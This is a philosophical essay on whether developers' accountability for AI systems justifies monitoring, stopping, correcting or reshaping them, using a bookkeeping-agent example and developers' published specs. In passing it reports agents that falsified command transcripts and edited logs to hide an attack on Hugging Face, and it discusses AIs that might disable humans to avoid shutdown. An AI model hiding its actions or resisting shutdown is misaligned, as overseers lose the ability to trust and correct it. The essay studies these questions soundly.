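The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss mistakes in the same cases where the AI tends to make them. Suppose the bookkeeping agent makes 20 mistakes a year, and the clerk misses one in ten of the mistakes her manager plants to test her. If her failures were independent of the agent's, she would miss two of the 20. But a forged email that convinces the agent may well convince her too. If she misses half of the agent's own mistakes, ten get through, five times as many as expected from the tests.

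In one study, people were less likely to accept a machine's answer uncritically when they had to form their own judgement first. Parasuraman and Manzey's participants became more alert when the system's reliability varied, which suggests that planting occasional errors may help. Ghanem adds that reviewers need regular practice without the machine, and that an accountable person needs real authority, information, competence and time.

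For the clerk, this would mean checking only the few payments whose account details had changed, phoning each tenant on a number already in the files, and being free to leave the rest until Monday. It would then be fair to blame her if she approved a changed account without calling. If she instead had to approve 400 payments before she could go home, most of the blame would belong to whoever gave her the job.

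## Does being accountable for an AI strengthen the claim to oversee it?

Being accountable for an AI strengthens the claim to oversee it. A clerk who has to approve 400 payments can reasonably say that if she will be blamed for the bad ones, she should be able to stop them. The software firm and the laboratory could say the same about the bookkeeping agent. But accountability supports watching and stopping an AI much more strongly than it supports changing the AI's values. It also gives the public a claim to oversee the developers.

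### From accountability to oversight

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers and operators are accountable for the harm that their AI does.
2. It is unfair to hold people accountable for what they cannot control.
3. Releasing them from accountability would leave a gap, because nobody could take their place.
4. So they should have control over the AI.

The first two claims conflict whenever a developer lacks control. Either excusing the developer or giving it control would resolve the conflict, but the third claim rules out excusing it.

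An AI might be answerable without being accountable, which matters if a court excuses the firm. If the mistake were a human bookkeeper's, the bookkeeper would still be there to blame, sack or sue. If it were made by an AI that was only answerable, the AI could tell the tenant why it paid the fraudster, but she would have nobody to hold to account. The explanation might also make people readier to excuse the firm, since something that can explain a decision looks like the party who made it.

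Not every excuse leaves a responsibility gap, since a careful firm may have had an accident. The third claim is more convincing when applied to the future. If developers could escape accountability by giving up control, they would have a reason to give it up, and then nobody would have the job of preventing the next bad payment.

### How much control does accountability require?

People can have to answer for a harm they are not to blame for, as the careful lorry driver does, even if they had no control over what happened. *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) gives the example of a man whose seizure makes him slap a woman. He still owes her an explanation and, if she is hurt, some help.

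The argument from fairness works best for blame and punishment. A firm that only has to explain a misdirected payment and refund £1,000 cannot call this unfair merely because it had no way to stop the payment. It would have an interest in more control, but that would not entitle it to control, just as a home insurer's interest in better locks does not entitle it to a key.

Even blame requires less control than one might expect. Van de Poel and Sand build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who think a person can be blameworthy without having been able to act otherwise. The act must come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, and the outcome must depend on the act in the right way. This dependence is hard to define. Suppose three people, unaware of one another, each pour a chemical into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. None of them could have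 saved the lake by holding back, yet all three seem responsible. It may be enough that each dose would have made the difference in some other situation, such as if one of the other two people had stayed home.

The laboratory, the software firm and the letting agency could share accountability for a payment in the same way. Each needs control over its own contribution. The laboratory therefore cannot demand a veto over every refund just because people might blame it for some.

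Responsibility also supports oversight more directly. The philosopher Robert Goodin, whom van de Poel and Sand follow, says that to "see to it" that something happens, a person must be satisfied that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if it is not. If the firm has a duty to see to it that deposits reach the right tenants, it also has a duty to monitor the agent and to correct or replace it when it fails. On this account, the firm oversees the agent because it owes tenants a working service, whether or not anyone would blame the firm.

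Van de Poel and Sand add that people sometimes take responsibility for something before they can control it, and then try to gain more control. Greta Thunberg, for example, took responsibility for doing something about climate change, which no individual controls. A developer that declares itself responsible for its models has a similar reason to seek control over them, but that reason does not by itself give it authority. Thunberg's commitment does not entitle her to close a power station, so she has to persuade the people who can.

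### How developers justify oversight

Anthropic comes closest to the argument from accountability in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. The constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say when the parties instructing Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic's stated reason is that current laws and norms make it the party ultimately responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it is wiser or more virtuous than anyone else.

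This argument rests more on Anthropic's role than on fairness. It supports oversight by Anthropic rather than by another company, but only if somebody should oversee Claude at all. Anthropic justifies the need for oversight mainly on safety grounds. Training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to help with something it finds seriously wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or resist shutdown.

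OpenAI gives a different justification. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, the companies that build on its models, and users. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should help without first asking for an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone else.

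OpenAI also argues that more intelligence would not settle which values a model should follow. If the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", the model would decide what that meant, and people would have no way to debate it. This argument is about who should make contested moral choices, and it would apply even if nobody held OpenAI accountable. OpenAI separately calls the Spec a transparency and accountability tool, because outsiders can use it to tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or intended. However, OpenAI's staff approve the final text, so the public can comment on it but has no final say.

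Microsoft links accountability and oversight most explicitly. One of its principles for responsible AI is that people should be accountable for AI systems, and it asks how to create oversight "so that humans can be accountable and in control". In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and will guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

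All three companies have a commercial interest in controlling what they sell, so their agreement that developers should have control is weak evidence that they are entitled to it. Their reasons are more informative. Anthropic relies mainly on safety, and OpenAI on human freedom and public debate. Accountability is part of Anthropic's and Microsoft's arguments, but none of the three relies on it alone.

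### Why not leave the AI switched off?

A firm that cannot control its agent could avoid unfair blame by not selling it. The argument from accountability therefore shows only that the firm should either control the agent or not deploy it. Some people would choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of principles for keeping people in charge of AI, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable.

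Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think giving up on autonomous machines altogether is an overreaction, because there are several ways to make their risks acceptable. Not deploying a system also has drawbacks. If a hospital keeps a good diagnostic system switched off, some patients will go without a diagnosis.

A better reply is that the firm must keep deciding whether to deploy its agent after releasing it. The firm may release the agent in January and learn in March that a certain kind of forged email fools it every time. The firm can then withdraw the agent only if it has kept the power to shut it down. So anyone who recommends against deploying uncontrollable systems should also want developers to keep an off-switch.

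The objection is stronger against intrusive oversight. If the firm could make its agent safe only by seriously wronging it, the firm's need for control would not justify doing so. The firm should not have built the agent, or at least should not have sold it.

### Authority over a danger of one's own making

Developers chose to build systems they only partly understand, and they now cite the resulting danger as a reason to have power over those systems. This is a little like someone who lets a danger they created get out of control, then claims a right to intrude on other people to contain it.

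A tiger is loose, so the neighbours should probably let somebody search for it. The owner may be the best person to do it if he knows the tiger's habits. But he should pay for any damage to the flower beds, and the police can tell him where to look and take over if he searches badly. Creating a danger increases a person's duty to deal with it. It may also give them the powers they need to do so, but no others.

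The same limit applies to developers. Being accountable for misdirected payments gives the firm a good reason to make its agent more suspicious of emails, but not to make it recommend the firm's own insurance to tenants. The firm may have other grounds for doing that, such as owning the software, but it cannot present a commercial decision as something its accountability requires.

Anthropic concedes part of this objection in its constitution. It writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure, but that it still takes full responsibility for its own actions. By admitting that it works under bad incentives, Anthropic also gives outsiders a reason to check how it uses its power.

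### A duty, a right and the public's claim

Suppose a lifeguard has a duty to watch the swimmers at a public pool. She can order an adult out of the water only because the pool's rules require swimmers to obey her. On a beach with no such rules, she could shout a warning, but a competent adult would be free to ignore it. Her duty to look after swimmers does not by itself give her a right to their obedience.

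A developer's duty to oversee its AI might likewise not entitle the developer to the AI's submission. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks base their duty of moral control partly on Goodin's idea that people should make sure they are in a position to fulfil their obligations, but that idea doesn't imply that everyone else has to give way to them.

This may not matter for present systems. Nobody needs a right against an elevator to stop it. Similarly, a developer that has a duty to other people to stop an AI is also free to stop it, unless the AI has its own claim to be left alone.

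But an AI that could weigh reasons would have a reason to accept oversight. If the bookkeeping agent pays the wrong account, the tenant loses her deposit, the firm may have to compensate her and the clerk may lose his or her job, while the agent loses nothing. Someone who risks other people's money ought to let them see what is being done with it and stop it, and an answerable agent should be able to understand why. This seems to be the best way to connect accountability with oversight, because it explains why the agent should cooperate and not only why its overseers want it to.

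It also explains why developers cannot be the only overseers. The tenant has as much at stake as the firm, and more than most of its staff, so she has a claim to some say in how the firm runs its service. Accountability to the public also requires a forum in Bovens's sense, and a company cannot fully act as its own forum. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central review that checks whether risks have been dealt with before release. This is a sensible precaution, but Microsoft is still reviewing its own work.

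Outsiders have called for more oversight. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post, complains that Anthropic's constitution is about "vibes, not rights". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* treats control as belonging to humanity, not to developers, and calls for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems.

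Developers' best reply is that public oversight usually has to work through them. California has asked a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, but such an order won't make a model safer if OpenAI cannot change what the model does. The public's claim against developers therefore gives developers a reason to keep control over their models, though they would hold that control partly on the public's behalf. A developer undermines its own argument if it cites its accountability as a reason to control a model and then prevents regulators from examining how it does so.

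### Parents and quarantine

Parents answer for a small child's conduct and have authority over her, but her interests limit how they may use it. If she breaks a neighbour's window, they can keep her indoors for the afternoon but can't send her out to work to pay for the glass. Their authority also shrinks as she grows up, and a court can take it away. If accountability gives developers authority of this kind, an AI's interests should limit it too.

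One reply is that parental authority exists mainly for the child's sake, whereas people oversee AI mainly to protect others. Quarantine is a closer comparison. Health officials may confine a traveller who has had contact with a dangerous disease, even though she has done nothing wrong and gains nothing from being confined. Officials have more power than a parent in one respect, since they can act against her interests. But they may hold her only as long as the danger lasts, must feed her and treat her decently, and may not use the confinement to try to change her political views.

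Doctors can test the traveller for the disease and let her go. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI's values are safe, so its confinement might never end. Anyone who relies on the comparison should therefore try to develop such a test and be ready to relax control over any system that passes. Anthropic writes in its constitution that it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. That is the right kind of commitment, although Anthropic would decide when there was enough trust.

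### Should an AI get a hearing?

Suppose the clerk stops a payment because the tenant's account number changed yesterday. The agent replies that it phoned the tenant on the number in her original lease, that she answered two security questions correctly, and that she will lose her new flat if the money doesn't arrive by five. If the clerk ignores this and the tenant loses the flat, the clerk bears some responsibility for the loss.

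The clerk owes it to the tenant to hear the agent's reasons, whatever she owes the agent. Listening to an AI that has good reasons is part of overseeing it competently, particularly when it knows more than the overseer. Van de Poel and Sand quote Ezio Di Nucci's "paradox of control", that people often have to hand control to software to gain more control over the result. If the agent is better than the clerk at recognising fraud, she may have less control over whether tenants get their money each time she overrules it on a hunch.

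But a dangerous system could use a hearing to persuade its overseer not to stop it. According to *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified transcripts of their commands and edited their logs to hide what they had done. An overseer who had to hear them out before acting would have been listening to unreliable accounts while the attack continued.

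The type of intervention should determine when the firm hears the agent's reasons. A short pause does little damage, so the clerk can stop the payment, then read the agent's reasons and check the call record. The firm should usually hear the agent's reasons before making a change that is hard to undo, such as deleting what the agent has learned about its clients. If the agent seems to be in the middle of an attack, the firm should stop it immediately and hear its reasons afterward. In every case people make the final decision, because they are the ones who have to defend it.

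A hearing is also useless if the firm has trained the agent to agree with whatever its overseers propose. Anthropic writes that it wants to know when Claude disagrees and will try to explain its own reasoning. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec primarily for people. A model given the reasons for its rules can at least argue about them, though training also influences whether it finds those reasons convincing.

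### Monitoring, stopping, correcting and reshaping

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A firm can have one of these abilities without the others. If it could switch its agent off at any moment but could not retrain it, it would still have a good deal of control, and it would be fair to blame the firm for leaving a dangerous agent running. The argument from accountability is therefore strong for some types of oversight and weak for others.

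| Type of oversight | In the refund service | Support from accountability | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Recording which emails the agent read and why it chose an account | Very strong, since nobody can prevent or explain what they cannot see | The privacy of tenants and clerks |
| Stopping | Holding a payment, or suspending the agent | Strong, since it prevents harm without requiring anyone to know the cause | Harm to people who depend on the service; permanent deletion needs a further reason |
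| Correcting | Retraining the agent to distrust a certain kind of forged email | Fairly strong when there is evidence of a fault | The change should fit the fault, and may affect other users of the same model |
| Reshaping values | Making the agent care less about tenants and more about landlords | Weak, unless the present values are themselves causing harm | Public debate about which values to choose, and the AI's interests if it has any |

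The boundary between correcting an AI and reshaping its values is not sharp. When the agent paid a suspicious caller to finish by five, it put speed before the tenant's money. Teaching it to put the money first would correct a fault and also change a value. Accountability supports this change because the value led to a harm that people have to answer for. Accountability would not support changing the agent's view of rent control just because the firm's owners disliked that view.

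Developers cannot avoid giving a model some values, because training always produces tendencies. The case for reshaping those values is therefore weak only for later changes, especially ones to which the system gives a considered objection. Reshaping can also go too far towards obedience. A developer that trained away every tendency to refuse would gain control but lose the check that human agents provided in Köbis and colleagues' experiments by refusing to cheat when instructed.

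Different parties need different types of oversight. The clerk needs to see what the agent is about to do and be able to stop it. The software firm also needs to limit which accounts the agent can reach and to keep records. Only the laboratory needs to retrain the model, and it can do that without reading each tenant's emails. Giving every accountable party every power would make it harder to work out who caused a mistake.

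### If the AI has interests

Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, thinks this question should not arise. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and have no interests, and that training them to think otherwise would make them much harder to control. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also believed that people were unjustly imprisoning them, they might have been even more dangerous.

The danger may be real, but it has no bearing on whether an AI has interests, just as the difficulty of running a prison has no bearing on whether the inmates have them. Suleyman's other reasons are more relevant. He argues, for one, that consciousness is very likely biological because it probably evolved to help organisms stay alive, and that language models have no comparable drive. But he concedes that the science is not settled, so the flat statement that AIs do not feel or suffer is too confident.

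Suleyman also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, because it trains Claude on a text that treats Claude's moral status as an open question and then takes Claude's uncertainty about it as a sign that Claude might matter morally. Suleyman is right that such remarks are poor evidence. But if a model learned from its training to deny having feelings or to say it is happy to serve, those statements are no better as evidence.

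Even an AI's sincere consent might not make control over it acceptable. Bales (2025), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if an AI had moral status, designing it to serve people willingly would violate its autonomy. If the developer chose the values that led to the consent, the consent looks less like permission and more like part of the control. The argument suggests that people should not treat an AI's agreeable character as proof that they owe it nothing, though it does not show that they must let a dangerous system run.

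Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, point out that many safety measures, including confinement, surveillance, deception and alteration, would raise serious ethical questions if people applied them to humans. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and protecting AI from people, and they recommend looking for measures that serve both aims.

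The table would therefore need to change if an AI had interests. Monitoring would still be easy to justify, though constant surveillance might burden the AI as well as users. Pausing would be much easier to defend than deletion, particularly if the developer kept the model's weights and could run it again. Correction would require evidence of a fault and reason to think milder measures would fail. Reshaping an AI's values against its considered objection would be the hardest to defend, since it might amount to replacing one individual with another.

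The interests of the people the AI could harm would count too, and humans would remain accountable for protecting them. Having interests does not entitle an AI or anyone else to send a tenant's deposit to a fraudster. As with quarantine, the developer would have to explain to the AI why the restriction was necessary, and lift it when it no longer was.

Some precautions demand little enough to be worth taking even when it is uncertain whether an AI has interests. Suleyman reports that after Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences and set up a blog because the model wanted to keep sharing its "musings and reflections". He regards this as a dangerous confusion. But the interview, unlike a right to refuse shutdown, did not reduce anyone's power to switch the model off, so it is weak evidence that taking an AI's possible interests seriously makes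 control impossible.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Suleyman, without relying on AI welfare. If an AI has goals that people would thwart by shutting it down, each side has a reason to disable the other first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides could gain more from continued trade than from fighting. The proposal covers only AIs capable of long-term plans. Owning property might also give a hostile AI more resources for a fight. The proposal's success would depend on people still being able to enforce the law against the AI, which requires some power to monitor and stop it.

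### If the AI becomes accountable

An AI that could own property and lose it in court would already be accountable in one respect. If it also became an appropriate target of blame, the tenant could hold it to account even if its developers were released from responsibility. The argument that developers' accountability for an AI strengthens their claim to oversee it would then be much weaker.

The firm would keep some of its claim to oversee the agent. It would still be accountable for choosing the agent and for the powers it gave it, and it would need enough control to make those choices well. An employer of human bookkeepers audits the accounts and can suspend anyone who seems to be stealing, even though the bookkeepers are accountable adults, but it cannot alter their brains. Similarly, people should presumably be able to monitor and stop an accountable AI's work, but change its values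 only if it agrees or there is a very serious danger.

Being accountable also doesn't make an agent safe. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wonder whether a machine with full moral agency might also have a weak or bad will, and whether people should then worry about killer robots. Human criminals are accountable, but the police still need the power to stop them. So if a change in the AI's status weakened the argument from accountability, the argument from safety, on which Anthropic mainly relies, would still hold.

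If a developer has more authority over an AI that cannot be held accountable, it also has an incentive to keep the AI that way, as an employer might keep apprentices unqualified so that they have to go on taking orders. Outsiders, and not the developer alone, should therefore judge whether a system has become fit to be held accountable.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that moral agents have their own duty of moral control. If an accountable bookkeeping agent found that a certain kind of email always deceived it, it would have to stop making payments based on such emails and tell the firm. It might even have to ask for retraining.
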